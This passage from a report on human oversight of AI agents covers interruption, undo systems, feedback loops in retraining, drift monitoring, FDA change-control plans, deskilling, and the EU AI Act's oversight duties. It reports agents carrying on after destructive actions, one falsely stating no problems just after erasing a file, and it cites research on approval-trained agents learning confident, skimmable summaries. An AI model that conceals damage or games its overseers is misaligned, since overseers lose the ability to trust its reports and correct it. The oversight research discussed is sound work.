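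Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving steps to monitoring the work. This is plausible, but most interruptions were not attempts to prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to add missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance. The study doesn't show how much harm their interruptions prevented.

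An agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. However, it may still fail to ask when it matters.

Interruption works only if the action lasts long enough for someone to notice it. An officer can stop the agent after the third of 300 wrong letters but not halfway through a payment that takes less than a second. The stop button should also cut off the agent's access to its tools, since the agent may keep running after a message telling it to stop. The lender has to decide what happens to half-finished work, such as a contract that has been signed when the payment hasn't been made.

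### Reversing what it did

Undoing an action requires someone to notice the mistake and have a way to repair it. In the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 31% of cases with a known outcome were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and in 40% at least some of the loss was permanent. People are more likely to post about disasters than about mistakes they fixed quickly, so these figures probably overstate how often damage lasts.

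Overseers also can't rely on the agent to report the damage. In 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong. Just after erasing a file, one agent said that no problems had occurred.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that makes it easier to reverse an agent's changes. It keeps the changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and it saves earlier versions as the agent works. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less of the user's time.

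When an agent's actions can be reversed, the user can judge what it has done instead of guessing what a command will do. But reviewing only at the end can waste hours if the agent went wrong at the start. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred checks during a task to a single check at the end. Some effects also can't be undone, such as a stranger reading a password.

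The lender can't keep a copy of the outside world, but it can hold new payments until the next morning, though this slows the service. For smaller reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

### Does this apply to clinics and factories?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from coding or simulated office work. Anthropic notes that people can test software before releasing it, but checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Standards also differ between fields. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including defence, banking and aviation. One, who works on driver assistance, aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. A check that misses 11% of dangerous commands could not meet that standard on its own. Bosch and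 colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an agent's authority has to match the safeguards around it.

Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action, because such rules create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiments give this some support, since people who answer many requests stop few dangerous ones. A legal requirement could therefore produce thousands of clicks with very little checking. Staff might prevent more harm if they spent the same hours on fewer requests with better information. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Hossain and colleagues' results also suggest that better information helps.

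Mandatory approval is easier to justify when it covers only consequential acts. A doctor signing prescriptions or an engineer opening valves may face dozens of decisions a day instead of hundreds of file operations. They have trained for these decisions and may know something that isn't in the record. A mistake can injure a patient or a neighbour who never agreed to the agent's error rate, and nobody can undo it. The automated check's 89% success rate can't justify removing the person from these decisions, because none of these studies tested such a check on prescriptions or valves.

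However, training does not guarantee appropriate responses to alerts. In the Kenyan trial, experts judged most of the clinical officers' responses to red alerts unjustified, even though the officers were treating real patients.

Much of the disagreement depends on how many acts count as consequential. Suppose the lender's agent handles 1,000 loans a month, with eight actions each, and a proper check takes five minutes. Officers would need 667 hours a month to approve every action, but only 17 hours to approve just the payments for the 200 loans above €3,000. They could realistically spend 17 hours on these checks.

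Mandatory approval therefore seems right for acts that are rare, hard to undo and harmful to others, as long as the deployer measures whether it works. If the officers stop only 14% of the wrong payments the analyst plants, their approval offers little protection, and the lender also needs an automatic block or a delay. If they stop nearly all of them and almost never find a real mistake, the lender could relax the requirement in stages, as Utah has done with AI prescribing.

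## Learning from feedback: outcomes, overrides and updates

Once the lender's agent has been paying out loans for a while, engineers can use three kinds of feedback to improve it.

- Observed outcomes are what happened afterwards, such as whether the borrower repaid.
- Overrides come from the officers, for example when one refuses a loan that the agent recommended.
- Ratings are users' opinions of the agent's work, such as a thumbs-up on a summary.

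Outcomes relate most directly to what the lender cares about, but they take months to arrive. Overrides arrive within minutes but show only that the officer and the agent disagreed. Ratings arrive just as quickly and measure whether the user was pleased. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, so an agent tuned on ratings might learn to reassure officers instead of informing them.

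Engineers can use this feedback to change three parts of the system, and each change needs a different person's approval.

| What changes | Example | Who should approve it | Check beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Retraining on last year's loans | Credit-risk analyst, with the head of lending's signature | A new silent trial |
| Stored memory or instructions | A note that one employer's payslips include an annual bonus | Data manager for facts, analyst for instructions | A rerun of past cases |
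| Thresholds and rules | Moving the cut-off for an officer's check from 4% to 3% | Head of lending | A count of the extra checks and errors |

Stored memory is the part of an agent that feedback can most easily change without anyone noticing. Suppose a loan officer tells the agent to ignore an old address on one applicant's credit report. If the agent saves this as a general instruction, it may ignore old addresses for every later applicant, including some who are using a stolen identity. The lender could let the agent propose such notes but apply them only to the current case until somebody approves them. The lender should also keep the previous version of everything it updates, including the model, because engineers can't remove one bad lesson from a model's weights as easily as they can delete a bad note.

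### How accurate records can mislead

An agent can learn the wrong lesson from accurate feedback. One reason is that the feedback can be incomplete. For example, a lender sees outcomes only for people it lent to.

1. In one year, 100 people who live on short contracts apply for large loans.
2. Officers phone them, approve the 20 who have savings, and refuse the other 80. Nobody writes the savings into the file.
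3. One of the 20 borrowers defaults. Of the 80 refused applicants, 24 would have defaulted.
4. The recorded default rate for short contracts is 5%, although it would have been 25% if the lender had approved everyone.
5. Engineers retrain the model on these records, and the agent starts recommending approval for nearly all such applicants.

The same gap can also preserve a mistake. If officers wrongly refuse a whole group, no repayments ever appear that could prove them wrong.

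Overrides cause a different problem because the person may be wrong. Suppose the agent is right on 950 of 1,000 applications. An officer rejects 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations, but also 95 of the 950 right ones, so 76% of her 125 overrides are mistakes. If engineers treat every override as the correct answer, they train the model on about three errors for every correction. An override is more useful as a reason to review the case. The worry is realistic, since experts in the Kenyan trial judged most of the clinical officers' responses to red alerts unjustified.

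The least obvious distortion comes from success. Suppose a hospital's model flags 200 patients as likely to deteriorate.

| | Deteriorate | Stay well | Alerts that look correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody treated them | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After treatment, which saves 60 | 40 | 160 | 20% |

The hospital's records contain only the bottom row. An analyst who reads them would conclude that four in five alerts were false, even though 60 of those alerts led to a rescue. A model retrained on these records would estimate a 20% risk for similar patients. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, these patients are no longer flagged or treated early, and 100 deteriorate instead of 40.

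### What happens when hospitals retrain

In 2023, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues estimated the size of this effect in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*. They used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what would happen if staff acted on a model's predictions. They varied how often staff followed the model and how well the treatment worked. One model predicted death and the other acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

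| Simulated situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses the death model, then retrains it once | The model's specificity falls by 9–39% |
| The hospital uses the kidney model, then builds a death model | The death model's specificity is 8–15% lower |
| The hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

The researchers held sensitivity at 90% in the first two situations, so the loss in performance appeared as more false alarms. The second situation shows that one model's success can worsen another model's performance. If kidney alerts lead staff to save some patients, the records used to train the death model make those patients look less ill than they were.

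Vaid and colleagues simulated the treatment effects, but real hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model or how much that will help. The simulation also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of data, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular percentage. They conclude that no single method of updating seems to work everywhere, and that hospitals may have to record when staff used a model.

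Developers have also encountered this problem outside simulations. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of a Scottish score that estimates patients' risk of emergency hospital admission. General practitioners could already see scores from the third version and may have acted on them, which could have altered the records used to build the fourth.

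Retraining can also help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared three policies for a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Without retraining, the model's average AUC from 2018 to 2023 was 0.875. Retraining every six months raised it to 0.893 and every three months to 0.892, so the extra updates did not improve performance. Because this was a simulation, no doctor was changing patients' outcomes in response to the predictions. Retraining looks safest when, as here, cases change for reasons unrelated to the model.

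Researchers know little about which situation a given hospital is in. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining and that it rewards developing new models more than maintaining existing ones.

### Watching for drift

Drift is a change in the cases, the data or the system that makes earlier test results unreliable. The lender's analyst can look for it in several places.

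| What she tracks | A warning sign | Delay | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming cases | Twice as many applicants on short contracts | None | Whether the advice is still right |
| Data quality | More credit reports come back empty | None | Whether the gaps affect decisions |
| The agent's output | It sends 8% of files to officers instead of 15% | None | Whether the cases or the agent changed |
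| Overrides | Officers reject twice as much advice | Days | Whether the officers are right |
| Outcomes | 60 borrowers miss a payment when the model predicted 40 | Months | What refused applicants would have done |

In the last row, the ratio of observed to expected outcomes is 60 / 40 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the predictions were right on average. Vanderbilt University Medical Center used this ratio on two models in daily use, one predicting readmission and the other suicidal behaviour, and found a different pattern of drift in each, according to *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare*.

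A model can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. In the simulation of hospital admissions, the model's AUC was slightly higher in the six later years than in training, so a manager who tracked only AUC would have thought the model was improving. But its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

The definition of an outcome can also change. In 2016, international guidelines adopted a new definition of sepsis based on organ damage. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that models trained on the older definition, such as Epic's, perform erratically against the new one.

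Delay is the main weakness of tracking outcomes. Suppose the agent pays out 500 small loans a month and normally 4% of borrowers miss a payment within six months, but in January the true rate rises to 6%. The analyst doesn't have complete results for January's loans until the end of July. At the old rate she would expect 20 missed payments, and she sees about 30. The normal month-to-month variation is about 4.4 (the square root of 500 × 0.04 × 0.96), so the increase is suspicious but could be chance. By the end of August she has two months of results, with 60 missed payments against 40 expected, and chance is an unlikely explanation. By then the agent has paid out 4,000 loans at the higher rate of missed payments, and about 80 more borrowers will miss a payment than the lender had planned for.

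Signals that arrive before outcomes are known can justify pausing a system. During the first wave of COVID-19, sepsis alert patterns changed at several hospitals, and one of them temporarily switched its alerts off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

Somebody also needs the authority to respond to feedback. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital examples, a clinical safety officer watches for drift, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patients' reports. A radiologist who corrects individual radiology reports needs a way to reach these officers.

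### Keeping a random sample

Random sampling can fill some of the gaps in feedback. In the simplest kind, random review, a second officer judges a few randomly chosen files without seeing the agent's advice or the first officer's decision. This produces a verdict in days, including on cases that nobody disputed. It takes staff time but harms no applicant. However, it can't show what would have happened if the lender had approved the people it refused, or if the hospital had not treated the patients it treated.

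To learn what would have happened under a different decision, the organisation has to make that decision in some randomly chosen cases. The lender could approve 8 of the 80 refused applicants on short contracts. At the true default rate of 30%, about two or three would default. Eight loans are too few to show much, but several years of them would correct the model's estimate that short contracts are safe. The hospital could withhold the alert for 20 of its 200 flagged patients. If doctors noticed nothing without the alert, about 10 would deteriorate, and the analyst would know that the alerts were right about half the time.

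The ethical objection is that treatment would have saved six of those ten. The hospital would be letting patients come to harm to improve its data, and those patients would gain nothing. Borrowers in the lender's sample could also suffer, since a loan they can't repay may leave them worse off than a refusal.

The objection is weaker when nobody yet knows whether the alerts help. A hospital can give alerts to a random half of its wards, and patients in the other half lose nothing proven to work. In a Polish trial of AI in colonoscopy, researchers switch the software on or off by date, which they considered acceptable because examinations with and without AI are both routine care. Once a hospital has good evidence that its alerts save people, this justification no longer applies. The hospital can still vary the alerts for patients very close to the cut-off, where the benefit is doubtful, and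 leave doctors free to treat anyone. It can also record every alert and treatment, as Vaid and colleagues suggest. But if staff treat every flagged patient, the hospital can't estimate the untreated risk from records alone, because it has no similar untreated patients for comparison.

The case is easier for the lender, which could offer its random sample smaller loans, exclude applicants who are already in serious debt, and treat the losses as the cost of the information.

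### Approving updates in advance

An organisation that has detected drift will want to update the model quickly, but each update may need a regulator's permission. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices ask for some of this permission in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Its current guidance dates from 18 August 2025. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should contain three parts:

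- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

The method in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covers data, retraining, evaluation and update procedures, as National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) explains. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make each change the plan describes without a new application. This applies to all three main routes to market, from the one for devices that resemble an existing product to the one for high-risk devices that need full approval. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application and what duties apply to labelling and quality control.

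For example, the manufacturer of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it once a year with the same inputs, and to release the new version only if it catches at least as many cases with no more false alarms. If the new version fails this test, the old one stays in use. To extend the model from adults to children, the manufacturer would probably have to apply again unless the plan had covered that change.

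Such a plan is useful because people set the pass mark before they know the result and before they have a new version they want to release. But if the manufacturer tests the new version on records from hospitals that already treat flagged patients, a model that has learned the misleading 20% risk could pass with a higher score than one that predicts the true 50%. The plan should therefore state how the test data account for treatment. Hospitals also still need their own checks, because the same sepsis model performed very differently from one hospital to another.

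In research covering 2023 to 2025, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI devices had no such plans and called this a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Regulators are still extending the approach. An international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for these plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed final guidance on them for medical devices in general.

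Agents built on language models fit the scheme less easily, because their behaviour can change with a new instruction, a stored note or a supplier's update. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices with generative AI and asked for comments on topics including monitoring after release (FDA, 2026). AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

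The FDA doesn't regulate loans, but the lender can copy the idea. Its head of lending might allow the analyst to recalibrate the agent's confidence every month, as long as the share of files sent to officers changes by no more than two percentage points. New data sources, new customer groups and any change to the €3,000 limit would still need a fresh decision.

### Do people lose skill?

People also change as they work with an agent, and software logs don't record which skills they have stopped practising. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

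Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Because the AI was on for some days and off for others, the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

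| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's markings become less motivated and less focused when they search alone.

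The study can't establish that AI was the cause, because it compares two periods and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients might have lowered the rate. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates were partly due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter more, did not change.

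In the right-hand column, examinations with AI also found fewer adenomas than examinations before AI was introduced, although that difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues infer that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them have become worse at working without it. Another explanation is that something lowered detection in all examinations after December 2021, with or without AI.

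van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) dispute the meaning of the result more than its cause. In a published letter they suggest that doctors may have moved their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This is harmless, they argue, unless the hospital lets the skills it needs without AI disappear. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

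A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With AI | After removal |
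|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group differed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with odds of detection from 24% lower to 12% higher, a range that excludes a loss as large as the Polish one. But the two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues, whose team included one of the Polish study's authors, think the loss may fade once the AI is gone. Some of the less experienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last period, and they had up to two years of ordinary practice in which to improve.

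A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline without AI either. A letter about it, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to a different risk in the same data. Doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the group without AI, possibly because the AI's markings drew their attention to trivial growths.

*Augmentation or erosion* concludes that the evidence of harm does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right, but an outage is still a practical concern for the lender. If the agent fails one morning, the lender's officers will have to work without it, like the Polish doctors who used AI on some days and not on others.

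### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think this loss is general and that AI agents will make it worse. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is for its rare failures.

1. Overseeing an agent takes expertise, sustained attention and an understanding of what the agent is doing at the time.
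2. People who use agents for long periods get less practice at the work itself and become passive observers.
3. They start to judge by shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests.
4. Developers may then use these people's approvals to evaluate and train the next version. If tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that write confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which makes careful checking harder still.

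The last step turns a gradual loss into a feedback loop, even if no developer intends it, but it is also the least tested. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and support its parts with separate studies instead of measuring the whole loop. Their evidence for the second step includes users' own reports and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. The Norwegian results are a reason to be cautious about that step. The fourth step follows more directly from the problem with overrides, because approvals, like overrides, are human judgements that may be wrong.

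They propose six groups of remedies. Some deal with the habit of clicking through approval requests, and others aim to preserve skill.

| Remedy | What it could mean at the lender |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Before approving a large loan, the officer writes down what evidence would change her mind |
| Choosing what needs a decision | The officer reviews related actions together, and software checks anything that needs no judgement |
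| Monitoring the oversight | The analyst looks for officers who no longer open the payslips when the sums get larger |
| Training and exercises | Officers regularly decide loans without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | Officers take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Design of the role | Nobody who earns a bonus on loan volume oversees approvals |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these measures, and particularly value those that still work when the overseer's judgement has weakened, such as breaks, rotation and planted errors. They suggest planting tests for the agent too, such as asking it to summarise a deleted file to see whether it admits that it can't. They also propose checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires.

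Monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may adapt to whatever the employer measures. For example, an officer who knows that the analyst counts opened payslips can open them without reading them. Users may also dislike systems that slow them down. Most of these remedies still need testing with agents.

People may find it harder to adapt to agents than they did to search engines, though that doesn't mean they will fail. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while it works. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

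They argue that better explanations and logs are necessary but won't solve the problem, because tools can't cure exhaustion after a long session. They also reject the idea that training agents on human preferences will make oversight unnecessary. Preferences are a poor guide if the people expressing them have stopped checking, so developers would need an independent measure of how good the oversight was. This second argument is their most convincing, because it holds even if people have lost no skill and are merely tired or busy.

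The lender could get such a measure from the sample of applications that officers decide before seeing the agent's advice. Sampling one in twenty of 1,000 monthly applications, at 20 minutes each, would take officers about 17 hours a month and keep them in practice.

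## Authority, responsibility and the legal duty of oversight

Suppose a loan officer approves a €15,000 loan on the agent's advice, and the customer turns out to have large debts that the agent never reported. The officer had the authority to refuse, but whether she could have noticed the missing debts depends on what her screen showed and how long she had to look at it. Liability, the legal duty to compensate someone or pay a penalty, is separate and usually falls more on the lender than on her.

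At a badly organised lender, different people might hold the authority, have the ability and face the consequences.

| | Authority to intervene | Ability to intervene well | Consequences when loans go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer with 15 seconds per file | Can refuse any large loan | Very little | Her name is on every decision |
| Credit-risk analyst | Cannot stop the agent | Sees defaults rising | None |
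| Head of lending | Can stop the agent | Depends on whether the analyst's figures arrive | Answers to the board |

### Blame without control

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the operator nearest to a failure can absorb the blame, which protects the technology. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. All 228 people on board died. Public attention focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had left them with little practice for that situation.

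Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight of AI can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, while everyone else believes a human is in control. The Robodebt employees who had to review debt notices while meeting volume targets were close to this position.

Some operators are still at fault under this concept. A loan officer who reads "credit bureau did not respond" and approves the loan anyway had the authority and ability to act. But disciplining an officer who could have done nothing differently with the time and information she had won't prevent more bad loans.

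### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in important areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and most coding agents would not count as high-risk.

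The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. They can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

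| Overseers must be able to | At the lender |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The officer knows that the agent misreads some scanned payslips |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that a long run of good advice makes people check less |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that "90%" is the chance of repayment |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | She can refuse a loan that the agent recommends |
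| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt the agent without leaving a payment half finished |

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. The deployer may act on such a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. The lender's automatic approval of small loans would not by itself break Article 14, but EU data protection law restricts decisions made entirely by machine.

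According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German technology association, states that data the deployer controls must be relevant to the system's purpose. *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, adds that deployers must monitor the system and, when a risk appears, suspend it and inform those concerned.

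An organisation can be both provider and deployer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) lists creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, as one way to become a provider. The lender's engineers built a credit agent on someone else's model, so the lender would probably have both sets of duties.

These duties fall on organisations, and the loan officer who clicks "approve" is neither a provider nor a deployer. That gives her some protection from fines under the Act, but Articles 14 and 26 don't stop her employer from blaming her. The two articles also cover competence and power much more fully than motivation. Sterz and colleagues list wanting to reduce risk as a condition for effective oversight, yet a lender could give its officers training, authority and a stop button while paying them a bonus for every loan.

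*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft law for paying little attention to overseers' own responsibilities. The final text still describes what overseers must be able to do in more detail than how well they must do it. Much therefore depends on how regulators interpret "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist would confirm that the lender has a stop button and a training course, while an experiment would measure how many wrong recommendations its officers catch.

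### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the main reasons. It leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
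| AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems in use before that date and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The rule for existing systems gives companies a reason to launch early. If the lender puts its agent into service in November 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply until it significantly changes the design, but if it waits until January 2028, they will apply at once. The exemption may not last long for an agent, because suppliers keep withdrawing old models and a replacement model could well count as a significant change. The rule could also discourage the lender from making an improvement that its officers need.

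Providers and deployers already have a related duty, in force since February 2025, to address their staff's understanding of AI. The July amendments weakened this duty, so they must now support staff in learning about AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The amended Act also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* listed guidance on the high-risk requirements and on deployers' duties among its plans for 2026. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) covered only which systems are high-risk and left those duties to later documents. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

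Organisations are also writing harmonised standards, and a provider that follows them can presume it complies with the law. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about this work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### The US rule on independent review

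Having a person in the loop doesn't reduce a provider's duties in the EU. According to Data Protection Report, under the Commission's draft guidelines a high-risk system stays high-risk even if people take part in its decisions. In US medicine, by contrast, software can fall outside device regulation if a professional is able to check its advice.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains the four conditions that Congress set. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms or a laboratory result, and it must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. Finally, it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on that advice.

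To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers give the professional:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the information that the software needs, and its required quality
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the study results
- the relevant facts about this patient, including anything missing or unexpected.

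The FDA also considers that software for critical, urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. Small differences in purpose can therefore change how the FDA treats a product.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still regulates the software as a device |
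|---|---|
| Predicts heart problems at some point in the future, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the scan itself |

National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe many situations in health care, so developers can't always predict whether the term will apply to their products.

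The rule sensibly recognises that a doctor can't review advice in ten seconds. But it depends on what the software is intended to make possible, and the FDA suggests that developers may need to test this with users only "in some cases". Doctors can see the sources and still misjudge the advice. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who saw support for the AI's wrong answer in a citation usually abandoned their own correct answer. If the software is exempt, the FDA doesn't review it as a device, and the doctor's judgement becomes the main safeguard. The doctor could then become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for advice that looked easier to check than it was.

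### Frameworks written for agents

Both sets of rules focus on a person reading a system's output. An agent also takes actions, which the person who accepts its advice may never see. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in which oversight starts before the agent acts. The authority asks organisations to choose suitable uses and limit the agent's tools and data, then define checkpoints where a person must give approval. The framework also covers technical controls and user training.

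Darapaneni and colleagues focus on the record an agent leaves. They treat prediction, recommendation, decision and execution as separate events, and want an auditable chain from the source data through these events to the effect and the feedback. They call this chain "decision–action lineage", and present their vocabulary as their own rather than an established standard. The lender's record of a €15,000 payment that went to the wrong account might look like this.

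| Event | Record | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Old account number, last confirmed three years ago | Data manager |
| Recommendation | "Approve, 90% likely to repay" | Credit-risk analyst |
| Decision | Officer approves after 40 seconds | Loan officer |
| Action | Agent pays into the old account | Engineer who set the payment checks |

Without the record, the lender would probably investigate the officer first, because she made the only visible human decision. The record shows that her decision was sound and that the fault was in the data and the payment. But it can't give anyone more time or authority, so it is more useful for assigning responsibility fairly than for preventing harm.

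### Green's case against relying on human oversight

A more basic objection is that laws requiring oversight may do harm. In 2022, the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. His argument has six steps.

1. Governments want to use algorithms but worry about errors, bias and rigid decisions. Many respond by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm.
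2. This protects the public only if people can do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing wrong advice and overriding it.
3. Research suggests that people often can't. They follow wrong advice and reject right advice, and explanations don't reliably help.
4. The requirement therefore leaves much of the original danger in place.
5. It still makes the algorithm look safe. Agencies can adopt flawed tools more easily, and they and their suppliers can shift responsibility to front-line staff.
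6. An agency should therefore have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should be able to review this case, and a democratic body should approve it, before the agency adopts the tool.

The evidence supports the third step fairly well. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and experts judged that most of the Kenyan clinical officers' responses to red alerts were unjustified. But in the child protection trial by Grimon and Mills, workers supported by an algorithm appeared to do better than the algorithm would have done alone.

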